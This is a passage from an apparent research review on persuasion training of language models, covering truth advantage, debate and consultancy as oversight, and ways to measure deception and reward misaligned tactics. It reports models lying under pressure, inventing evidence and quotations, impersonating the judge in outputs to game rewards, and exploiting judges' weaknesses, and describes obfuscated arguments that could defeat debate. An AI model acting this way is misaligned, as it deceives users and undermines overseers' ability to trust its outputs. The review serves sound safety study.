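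The true side can also gain an advantage because a model may not argue for the false side when told to. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to argue for a theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations. More often it argued against the theory, and average belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. This result had little to do with people's judgment, so training the model further on a persuasiveness score might remove the advantage.

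### What people are willing to post

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. After Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

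Since these three models moved private belief by similar amounts in both directions, people seem more careful about what they share than about what they believe. Costello and colleagues suggest that people fear that sharing something false would hurt their reputation. If so, a score based on what people share would follow the truth better than one based on what they believe. But nobody in the study posted anything, and people may be less careful on a real platform, where sharing takes one click.

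### What the receiver already knows

Quiz questions allow a cleaner test because each has a definite right answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for right answers and paid human persuaders whenever a quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was promoting. Other quiz takers chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group worked alone.

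The control group got 70.2% of questions right. When Claude argued for right answers, accuracy rose to 82.4%, and when it argued for wrong ones, accuracy fell to 55.1%. The paid humans had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%.

Claude lowered quiz takers' accuracy by more (15.1 percentage points) than it raised it (12.2). But the control group's results suggest that, without persuasion, far more answers would have been right than wrong. On balance, Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right. For the human persuaders, the figures were 26% and 11%. By this measure the true side had a clear advantage, probably because many quiz takers already knew the answer and were hard to talk out of it.

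If so, the advantage should disappear on questions that people know little about. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) chose 30 questions about science, logic and probability that students answered no better than chance. In the last of five conversations, GPT-4.5 argued against the student's answer to a question they had been very unsure about. It persuaded the student 82% of the time when its answer was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that could easily be chance. In the first conversation, about a question the student had felt sure of, it succeeded more often when it was right (81% compared with 61%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage only when people were already very confident in their answer.

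In the earlier formula, knowledge raises c, the chance that the receiver detects a false claim. A persuader can therefore mislead people most easily on the subjects they know least about, which are also the ones they are most likely to ask for advice on.

People can make up for a lack of knowledge by learning whom to trust, but only if they find out who was right. When Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each conversation, participants learned to follow an adviser 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. In the quiz experiment, Claude's success rate fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not clearly decline when it argued for right ones. The quiz takers may have been catching errors on questions they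 knew something about, then trusting Claude less on the rest.

### Debate and consultancy

A second persuader can supply knowledge that the receiver lacks. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. They assumed that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a lie against an equally capable opponent.

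Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can often question the model. Consultancy is similar to training a chatbot on human approval. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that it also resembles the everyday situation of deciding whether to accept a single model's answer.

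More persuasive models affect the judge differently in the two set-ups. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge with probability a when its answer is right and b when its answer is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then

(a + 1 − b) / 2

A consultant that succeeds 80% of the time when right and 50% when wrong leaves the judge 65% accurate. If training raises these figures to 95% and 85%, the consultant is more persuasive on both sides, but the judge's accuracy falls to 55%. A consultant that always succeeds leaves the judge at 50%, no better than guessing. In debate, one side's win is the other side's loss, so the judge's accuracy is the share of debates that the right side wins. Making both debaters more persuasive helps the judge as long as the right side benefits more.

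*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judge could not. A tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. The best results came from GPT-4-Turbo, which chose the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments at each step.

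| Help given to the judge | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues varied persuasiveness by using different models, changing the number of candidate arguments, and sometimes having a model criticise and revise its arguments. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because they improved more when defending the right answer than when defending the wrong one, but more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that chatbots start out good at arguing for right answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones, so consultants had more room to improve when defending wrong answers.

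Part of the gap between debate and consultancy came from the judge agreeing too readily with consultants. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the model judge agreed with Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If a consultant is wrong half the time, a judge that agrees with it 90% of the time can be at most 60% accurate, however good the arguments are.

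### What debaters learned from training

Khan and colleagues selected arguments without changing any model's weights. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to win debates about the same kind of story. They first had it imitate transcripts of earlier debates. Then they had it debate copies of itself and trained it to prefer the speeches that left the judge more confident in its side. They trained a consultant the same way, but without an opponent. To make the judge less agreeable, they fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on verdicts that people had given in earlier experiments.

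Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although the reward did not depend on which answer was right. The consultant also became more persuasive, convincing the judge in about half of cases, up from 36%, but this did not make the judge more accurate.

By the end of training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start. The consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The debater's skill also carried over to GPT-4o, a judge it hadn't trained with. Its win rates with GPT-4o and the original judge correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultant. This suggests that the consultant had partly learned the weaknesses of one particular judge, as an AI prosecutor might if it trained with a single AI juror.

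An obvious explanation is that the debaters exposed each other's errors, but Arnesen and colleagues found little sign of this. To find out what helped the judge, they compared four arrangements:

- With a single consultant, the judge was 68% accurate.
- When the judge assessed a consultant for each answer separately and they averaged the results, accuracy was 72%.
- When the judge read both consultants' speeches together, accuracy was 75%.
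- In debate, where each side could reply to the other, accuracy was 77%.

Seeing the case for both answers therefore accounts for 7 points of the 9-point difference between consultancy and debate. The other 2 points can't all be due to replies, because the debaters and consultants also had different training. Debates with one round of speeches, and so no replies, were as accurate as those with two.

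### Verified quotations and flaws nobody can find

These experiments gave the true side some help that it often lacks elsewhere. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell. Also, the debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the text. A more capable model might instead reason better than the judge, and it couldn't prove its reasoning right with a quotation.

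Gains were smaller on other tasks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) again found that debate beat consultancy, but described consultancy as probably a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges did not do significantly better with debate than when they answered alone without the article.

Debate could also fail if neither side can find the flaw in an argument. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a proof with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and nobody can tell which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, but any step it picks to challenge has a 99% chance of being correct. A judge who checks that step will usually side with the dishonest debater. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and Arnesen and colleagues warn that stronger models might discover the tactic. According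 to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), theorists have since found conditions under which debates that split a question into smaller ones remain reliable despite such arguments. The result applies to idealised debates, and the experiments described here don't test it.

### Debates on contested facts

People often have strong opinions before they hear a debate, unlike judges of a debate about an unfamiliar science-fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes debates on disputed factual claims about COVID-19. Human judges were about 10% more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. The improvement was 15.2% for people with mainstream views but only 4.7% for sceptics, who had the most to correct.

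In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). There was no hidden text or quotation tool. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each human judge saw only one debate. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

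Carro and colleagues present this as support for using debate to help people supervise AI. The evidence is encouraging, but the effect is modest. The percentages suggest a group of about 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. The debate group also happened to start 10 points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Weighted voting among several human judges produced the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

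Debate helped model judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. When similar judges discussed a case as a panel, a minority switched to the majority's answer more often when the minority was right than when it was wrong. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. One possible reason is that similar judges make similar mistakes, so the members of a wrong majority make the same plausible argument to anyone who disagrees.

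### When persuasion training moved judges toward the truth

In all the successful cases, the persuader faced an opponent. The research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each of a small set of difficult problems and selected those that a weaker judge found most convincing. On programming problems, stronger selection made the solutions more convincing but less accurate. Accuracy no longer fell when a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge scored it. Selecting the most effective criticisms made no measurable difference, so an ordinary critic was enough. On a set of visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic, so r was already positive there.

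Kenton and colleagues found a similar benefit in their experiment on mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the model didn't learn to do this. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers themselves. The larger benefit was that accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of declining. This matters outside mathematics, where developers often can't measure accuracy and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

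Showing the judge two solutions side by side did not work as a substitute for a critic and made the model exploit the judge's weaknesses even faster. This seems to conflict with Arnesen and colleagues' finding that most of the benefit of debate came from comparison. The difference may be that in their study one of the two answers was always right. Two solutions from the same model can both be wrong, and the judge then rewards whichever looks better.

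The critic also has to know more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairs of models on code and logic problems. Debate beat consultancy in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. It had no effect in the other two, where the judge verified far less once a critic was present. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, some judges in those two pairs merely summarised the criticism.

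Critics also learn to persuade, sometimes dishonestly. Kenton and colleagues prompted the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose only when the judge rejected them. It often conceded early in training but rarely later. In preliminary runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training probably leads models to exploit the judge unless such limits are imposed. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed errors that didn't exist. Letting the first model reply made the judge more reliable again, although both sides resorted to capital letters and accusations.

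The reward could also override an instruction to mislead. When Kenton and colleagues told the model to give wrong answers, training with a critic brought its accuracy back to about the same peak, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. A judge can check a mathematical argument step by step, but they warn that on questions of value, or where there is no agreed answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from reasoning that only sounds plausible.

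## How to detect and measure the gap

A developer who trains a model to sell watch cases or win votes doesn't have an answer key like the one Kenton and colleagues had for their mathematics problems. Training produces a persuasiveness score, but the developer has to measure accuracy and fairness separately.

### Two curves and a baseline

Before training starts, the developer should write down a target that doesn't depend on how receivers react. For the watch case, it could be the share of pitches with a claim that the product description doesn't support. The developer should also decide in advance how to treat doubtful claims and which products to test on, and none of those products should appear in the training data. If these choices are left until after training, the developer can easily settle on a version of the target that the trained model happens to meet.

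During training, the developer saves copies of the model (checkpoints) and records both the score and the target for each one. The untrained model is the baseline, so the developer tests it with the same instructions and products as the later checkpoints. The developer can also record the score with a second receiver that the model didn't train against. If the score rises only with the training receiver, the model has probably learned that receiver's quirks.

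Longer messages complicate the comparison because they have more room for errors. Suppose the untrained model makes five claims per pitch, the trained model makes ten, and 4% of each model's claims are false. If errors are independent, about 18% of the untrained model's pitches and 34% of the trained model's will contain at least one false claim, even though the claims are equally reliable. To find out whether training made the claims less reliable or only more numerous, the developer can hold both models to the same length and number of claims. Selecting the trained model's shortest pitches would be a worse method, because they may be unusual in other ways. The unrestricted comparison still matters because customers will read the long pitches.

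| Persuasiveness score | Accuracy | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The score and accuracy go together so far (r is positive) |
| Rises | Stays flat | Divergence: the model is improving in ways unrelated to accuracy |
| Rises | Rises, then falls | Overoptimisation after the peak, so an earlier checkpoint is better |
| Rises | Falls from the start | Divergence: r is probably negative even among ordinary replies |
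| Stays flat | Falls | Not divergence, because the model loses accuracy without becoming more persuasive |

A flat accuracy curve can also mean that the audit was too small to detect a decline. Accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to the persuasion score, since any further training can disturb what a model has already learned. A control run of the same length with an unrelated reward would show how much of the decline to expect anyway. Fairness needs its own curves, because a pitch can become less fair while every claim in it stays true.

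### What each instrument catches

The most direct way to measure accuracy is to check each claim against a source. This works best with a closed list of evidence, as in the courtroom game. Wei and colleagues found that a judge model couldn't reliably spot fabrications when they just asked it to. They instead had it list the real evidence that an argument used, then separate invented facts from other unsupported statements, such as unjustified inferences. If the source list is incomplete, the check will count some true claims as inventions. It also misses omissions, since it looks only at what the message contains. To validate it, people can check a sample of claims against the same sources without seeing the model's verdicts.

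An audit of strategies checks for pressure as well as falsehood. For most tactics, Wei and colleagues gave the judge model one definition at a time, with an example from an unrelated topic, and asked whether the argument used that tactic. They told it to ignore how persuasive the argument was. The results depend on the definitions, and people may disagree about where encouragement ends and coercion begins. Auditors should therefore check that human labellers apply the definitions consistently before comparing the model's labels with theirs. If the labellers disagree with each other, high agreement between the model and one of them is weak evidence that the model labels tactics correctly.

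The evaluators' false positive rate is calculated from people's own verdicts, so it doesn't require a model as a judge. It does require questions with known answers, and it depends on how much time and help the evaluators get. The rate can fall just because evaluators reject more answers, and it reaches zero if they reject everything, so researchers also need to report how many right answers they accept.

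Researchers can also have the model argue for true and false positions, assigned at random, and compare how persuasive it is on each side. As with the consultants, a model can become more persuasive on both sides while the advantage of arguing for the true one shrinks. Researchers don't need a list of tactics for this test, because it picks up the effect of any method of persuasion, including selective truth. The results can mislead when the model refuses to argue for the false side or when receivers already know the answers. If the receivers are simulated, researchers should repeat some of the conversations with people.

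None of these instruments measures fairness to the opposing side, which calls for mirror-image requests.

### When an automated auditor is good enough

Chance can inflate simple agreement, and may have done so for the graders of political even-handedness. If a tactic appears in 5% of messages, two people who each flag 5% at random will agree on 90.5% of the messages. An auditor that agrees with people on 95% therefore has a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, of only 0.47. On the Landis and Koch scale, which Wei and colleagues cite, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement and higher values as almost perfect.

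Even a high kappa may not be enough when the problem is rare. Suppose 0.91% of pitches misrepresent the product, as with El and Zou's untrained Qwen model. An auditor that catches 80% of these pitches and wrongly flags 1% of the others will report a rate of 1.7%, and more than half of its flags will be wrong. For rare problems, the false-alarm rate should be well below the rate of the problem, or people should check every flagged message.

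The auditor's error rates also need to be similar before and after training. If training makes pitches more forceful and the auditor tends to flag forceful writing, its false-alarm rate might rise from 1% to 2%, and misrepresentation would appear to increase when it hadn't. Human labellers should therefore see both flagged and unflagged messages from each model, without knowing which model wrote them. A developer can reasonably rely on the auditor if its labels match human labels about as often as human labellers match each other, and if its errors couldn't account for the difference between the models.

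### How many messages to check

El and Zou reported that misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. To plan an audit that could confirm such a difference, researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and aim for an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of messages needed from each model is then approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

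Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the bell curve values for the 5% and 80%. With these rates, the part in square brackets is 0.0231 and the squared difference is 0.000027, so n is about 6,700. Rounding the rates to 0.9% and 1.4% raises n to about 7,100. El and Zou checked 1,024 pitches per model, which gave them only about a one in five chance of detecting a difference of this size.

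Larger differences can be detected with far fewer messages. About 500 per model would be enough for the increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%.

These numbers are for an auditor that makes no mistakes. With the auditor described earlier, which catches 80% of misrepresentations and wrongly flags 1% of other pitches, the reported rates would be about 1.7% and 2.1%. The audit would then need about 17,600 pitches per model, so improving the auditor may cost less than enlarging the sample. Testing for many problems at once also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer runs ten independent tests at the 5% level and training has changed nothing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a change.

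### Measuring what the listener ends up believing

Researchers can detect statements that are literally true but misleading by examining the receiver's beliefs instead of the persuader's words. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose such a metric, belief misalignment, in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*. They tested it on four kinds of conversation between two models: a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and two negotiators dividing a set of objects. Wei and colleagues took their house and nutrition tests from the first two.

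Each conversation involves a set of facts with known values. Another model estimates what the listener believes about each fact, before the conversation and after each of the persuader's messages. Then:

belief misalignment = (errors at the end − errors at the start) / number of messages

A positive value means the listener ended up further from the truth. In one of the paper's examples, an honest seller describes a house to a buyer who starts out believing it has all five features.

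| | Big | Garage | Quiet | Basement | Backyard | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | no | yes | no | yes | |
| Buyer at the start | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| After first update | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| After second update | yes | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| After third update | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 0 |

The buyer's errors fall from two to zero over three updates, so belief misalignment is (0 − 2)/3, or −0.67. An older metric, deceptive regret, counts every change in belief, whether toward the truth or away from it. The buyer changes two beliefs, then three, then one, so deceptive regret is (2 + 3 + 1)/3, or 2. That is near the top of the typical range for this task, 0 to 2.5, so the metric makes the honest seller look deceptive.

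The same example shows that the new metric relies on noisy estimates. The buyer's estimated belief about the backyard changes after the first message, although the seller hasn't mentioned a backyard. This noise could affect the result in short conversations.

To compare the metrics with human judgment, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate 60 conversations from 1 to 5 for deceptiveness.

| Metric | Correlation with human ratings |
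|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.79 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.74 |
| Share of messages a judge model calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Share of messages a judge model calls false | 0.61 |
| Judge model's rating of deceptiveness | 0.58 |

Belief misalignment correlates best with people's ratings, but with only 60 conversations, the 95% interval for its correlation is roughly 0.67 to 0.87. Its lead over deceptive regret could easily be chance. Deceptive regret doesn't depend on what is true, so its high correlation suggests that people's ratings partly reflect how much the listener's mind changed.

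Another way to validate a metric is to check whether it rises when a model is told to lie. In the house task, telling the seller to lie raised belief misalignment for three of the eight models, lowered it for four and left one unchanged. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, belief misalignment was 0.68 by default, 0.47 with an instruction to lie and 0.75 with an instruction to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training may override the instruction to lie. Alternatively, the metric may not measure deception very well in this task.

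### Misleading someone with true statements

Abdulhai and colleagues use one of their charity conversations to show that the belief misalignment metric detects omission. The worker talks at length about a planned kitchen in Kenya but avoids mentioning that the charity lacks the staff it would like and hasn't yet helped 100 children. The judge model labels none of the messages deceptive, but belief misalignment is 0.25.

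But the belief estimates in the paper show that the 0.25 doesn't come from the omitted facts. The donor was wrong about the staff and the 100 children at both the start and the end, so these errors cancel out in the subtraction. The score comes from two new errors: the donor came to believe that the charity had high administrative costs and that it was not planning the kitchen. The worker wasn't trying to suggest either of these. Because the formula subtracts the errors a listener starts with, it can't detect an omission that leaves an existing mistake in place.

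Counting only the errors at the end avoids this problem. In another of the paper's examples, a customer asks a support agent whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the agent replies that it has "a vibrant, responsive panel that feels intuitive and modern". The customer ends up believing that the laptop has all five desired features when it has only two. Abdulhai and colleagues score this conversation 0.6. That is the share of the customer's final beliefs that are wrong (three out of five), not the result of their formula.

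If we count only a listener's final errors, we blame the persuader for mistakes the listener would have made anyway. A fairer test would compare the listener with a similar one who was given all the relevant evidence. For the watch case with 600 one-star reviews, one group of shoppers could read the pitch and another could read a neutral summary of all 1,000 reviews. If the first group expected the case to last much longer than the second group did, the pitch would have misled them, even if every sentence in it was accurate.

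### Using belief misalignment as a reward

Abdulhai and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to lower belief misalignment in the house task. Their best version scored 0.11, which they report as a 77.6% reduction from the Instruct model's 0.49. However, they trained the base model, which scored 0.42, so the reduction from their starting point is 74%.

Either percentage is hard to interpret because the scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, zero meant no net change in the listener's errors, and values in the house task usually ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling is linear over that range, no change corresponds to about 0.67, so both the untrained and the trained models left buyers closer to the truth on average. The improvement may well be real, but the figure of "77.6% less deception" depends on where the scale starts.

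The seller's task reward fell from 0.52 to 0.40, which Abdulhai and colleagues don't regard as a significant sacrifice. Training for honesty may not have caused the drop, since a version trained only to maximise the task reward also scored 0.40. Training the seller to imitate a filtered set of conversations reduced belief misalignment to 0.25 with no loss of reward. The paper reports only task reward and belief misalignment for these models, so it doesn't show whether the sellers would also score as more honest on a measure they weren't trained on.

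### Separating dishonesty from inaccuracy

The self-recognition test of the model prosecutors separated lies from claims the model itself accepted as true. A neutral question can make the same distinction for a sales pitch. A pitch that calls a water-resistant watch case waterproof is dishonest if the model answers "water-resistant" to a neutral question, and merely inaccurate if it answers "waterproof" again. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on 1,500 examples written by people.

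Each example uses a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt pressures the model to answer falsely, for example in a press statement. Several neutral prompts test whether the model has a consistent belief about the answer. A judge model extracts the position taken in each response, and a program compares them. A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie, while a belief that contradicts the facts counts as an inaccuracy.

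Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025 and found that lying was common. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Among 27 models, those built with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so greater knowledge evidently doesn't make a model more honest.

More recent honesty scores are much better for some models. The score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The highest score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, is 96.3%. In an independent test of seven newer models, previewed in *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, two were far more honest than the old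 trend would predict, but most of the others still followed it.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. An earlier xAI model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a rate of 71.9%, above the company's own limit of 50%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. These figures don't show how much the models improved, because xAI has since changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. The change is reasonable, but it makes the newer rates impossible to compare with the older ones or with other companies' scores.

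Scale Labs reports that models evade the question or show no consistent belief in about 25% to 35% of cases, and honesty scores count all of these as not lying. A score of 96% could therefore mean that the model was openly honest in only about two-thirds of cases. The automated grading agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 examples, which was good enough to separate 27% from 63% but is a weak basis for ranking models that differ by a few points.

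MASK also excludes omissions by design. Its published scores are for finished models, so they can't show how persuasion training affects honesty. A developer could measure this effect by running the test on each checkpoint.

### Persuasion outside the training topics

An audit that covers only the training topics can miss changes elsewhere. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, would start persuading people without being told to. They used 600 claims, ranging from plain facts to conspiracy theories and incitements to serious harm. A simulated user doubted each claim, and an evaluator model judged whether Qwen's first reply tried to persuade the user to accept it.

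The researchers first used persona vectors, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany a trait such as sycophancy. Adding one of these patterns while the model writes, known as steering, strengthens the trait. Steering toward evil, sycophancy or hallucination changed the model's character as expected but didn't reliably make it attempt more persuasion. Steering with a vector built from examples of persuasion didn't either.

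Fine-tuning had a much clearer effect. Chang and colleagues trained the model on about 1,000 persuasive arguments about harmless topics, after removing all those written to be deceptive.

| Type of claim | Persuasion attempts before | Persuasion attempts after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless facts | 91% | 93% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Controversial claims | 78% | 77% |
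| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Clearly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

Training on harmless persuasion made the model much more likely to argue for conspiracy theories. When a user said that AI needs legal limits, the original model agreed that regulation mattered, while the fine-tuned one replied that such limits "can stifle progress and limit creativity". The increase in arguments for clearly harmful acts is less certain, because it amounts to four replies if each category has 100 claims, and the result comes from a single training run.

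The study measured attempts to persuade, not changes in belief, and the model learned from examples instead of a persuasiveness score. The results still give developers a reason to include unrelated and harmful topics in their audits, even when the training data look safe. They are weaker evidence on whether persona vectors could serve as an alarm, because steering tests whether adding a pattern causes persuasion, and a pattern that doesn't cause persuasion might still accompany it. But the probe in Wen and colleagues' experiment failed, so developers would need to test such an alarm on models that had learned to persuade.

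### Keeping one measure out of training

Once a developer rewards a model for scoring well on an accuracy measure, that measure becomes a proxy objective too. For example, the auditor that Wei and colleagues used counts an invented witness as a fabrication but doesn't count an unjustified inference. A model trained against this auditor could replace "a neighbour saw him" with "a neighbour must have seen him", which would lower the number of fabrications counted without making the argument much fairer.

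Wei and colleagues used the same judge model to penalise misaligned tactics during training and to count them afterwards. Abdulhai and colleagues also evaluated their trained sellers with the metric they had used as the reward.

At least one measure should therefore play no part in training. It should also use a different method from the measure in the reward, because two judge models with similar instructions may miss the same errors. If the reward uses an automated audit of claims, the held-back measure could test what human readers believe afterwards. If the audit found 70% fewer false claims after training but readers' errors fell by only 10%, the model would mostly have learned to pass the audit. Keeping test questions private, as MASK does with 500 of its examples, stops a model from memorising answers, but not from learning habits that the grader rewards, such as evasion.

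A held-back measure also becomes less reliable when a developer uses it to choose between checkpoints, even without training on it. Suppose 12 checkpoints are equally accurate and the measure has a standard error of one percentage point. The highest-scoring checkpoint will then appear about 1.6 points more accurate than it is, for the same reason that best-of-n selection picks replies with unusually high scores. The developer can correct for this by reporting the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on a fresh set of messages, but repeated choices will still gradually favour models that suit the measure. The final check should therefore use a measure that has not influenced any earlier decision.

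## Changing what the persuader is rewarded for

Wei and colleagues tried four ways to stop their model prosecutors from inventing facts. They began with the simplest, telling the models to stop, and then tried honest examples, a penalty for misaligned tactics, and training in how to recognise fabrications. Only the penalty greatly reduced misaligned tactics during reinforcement learning.

### Instructions and clean examples

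The instructions defined every tactic and banned the misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, they reduced the number of different misaligned tactics per game by 6.2% for the 4B model and 13.8% for the 8B model.

Adding clean examples helped more. The researchers had a model argue 200 of the training cases, kept 614 games in which the auditor found no misaligned tactics, and fine-tuned the prosecutor on them. Misaligned tactics fell by 19.2% for the 4B model and 27.2% for the 8B model when the prosecutor's own starting model wrote the examples, and by 45.1% and 16.4% when GPT-5.4-mini wrote them.

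With both approaches, the prosecutors returned to misaligned tactics within 100 steps of training on belief shift alone. Those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still used fewer of these tactics at that stage than models given no examples. Instructions and examples change how the models behave at the start of training, but the training still rewards whatever convinces the juror.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't solve this either. Wei and colleagues included a small penalty of this kind in their runs. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also used one when training Qwen3-8B to bargain for its own gain, and the model still became less honest, whether it played the informed or the uninformed party.

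Training on honest examples may have a longer-lasting effect if the model isn't later rewarded for persuasion. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested customer-service agents that knew a customer was owed something, such as a refund, but had a business reason to deny it. Fine-tuning on the most honest of several dialogues made the agents lie less often. Fine-tuning on dialogues that favoured the company didn't significantly increase lying, so selecting for commercial benefit doesn't always make agents less honest. However, the paper fine-tuned only a few open models, and it used selected examples instead of reinforcement learning.

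### A deduction for each misaligned tactic

Wei and colleagues next changed the reward itself:

reward = belief shift + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of different misaligned tactics

The auditor decided which tactics each game contained. All the prosecutors had the written instructions, and some had also learned from clean examples. The table shows the changes after 200 steps.

| Prosecutor | Misaligned tactics per game | Belief shift |
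|---|---|---|
| 4B, no examples | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| 8B, no examples | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| 4B, examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| 8B, examples from GPT-5.4-mini | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The penalty limited how persuasive the prosecutors became. Training on belief shift alone had increased their persuasiveness by about 76% for the 4B model and 132% for the 8B model, in half as many steps. Still, with examples from GPT-5.4-mini, both small models ended up with a similar balance of persuasion and misaligned tactics to GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Examples from the prosecutor's own starting model made little difference to the final result.

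Better examples may help because GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same case. If every attempt contains a fabrication, they all lose 0.3 and the penalty has no effect on the comparison. A model that sometimes argues honestly gives GRPO better attempts to reinforce.

The penalty reduced coercive tactics more than distortive ones, including in the house-viewing and nutrition tests. It therefore did more for fairness to the receiver than for accuracy. A prosecutor can stop telling the juror what to believe and keep the rest of its argument, but giving up an invented confession may mean giving up its strongest point.

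The penalty didn't make the model treat the evidence more fairly, because leaving out evidence doesn't count as a misaligned tactic. In the case of the stolen clothes, the penalised 4B model stopped inventing confessions. But in the two rounds that Wei and colleagues print, it never mentioned the testimony of Ackerman's wife. It also argued against "an innocent mix-up" instead of addressing the defence's claim that the fight began after the sailor made advances to her.

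A developer could penalise omissions too. The auditor already lists the real evidence that an argument uses, so a program could work out what is missing. Someone would still have to decide which omissions matter, and a prosecutor who has to present the whole case for the defence is no longer doing the same task. Fairness to the opposing side would need another term in the reward, based on mirror-image requests.

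### Recognising a fabrication and avoiding one

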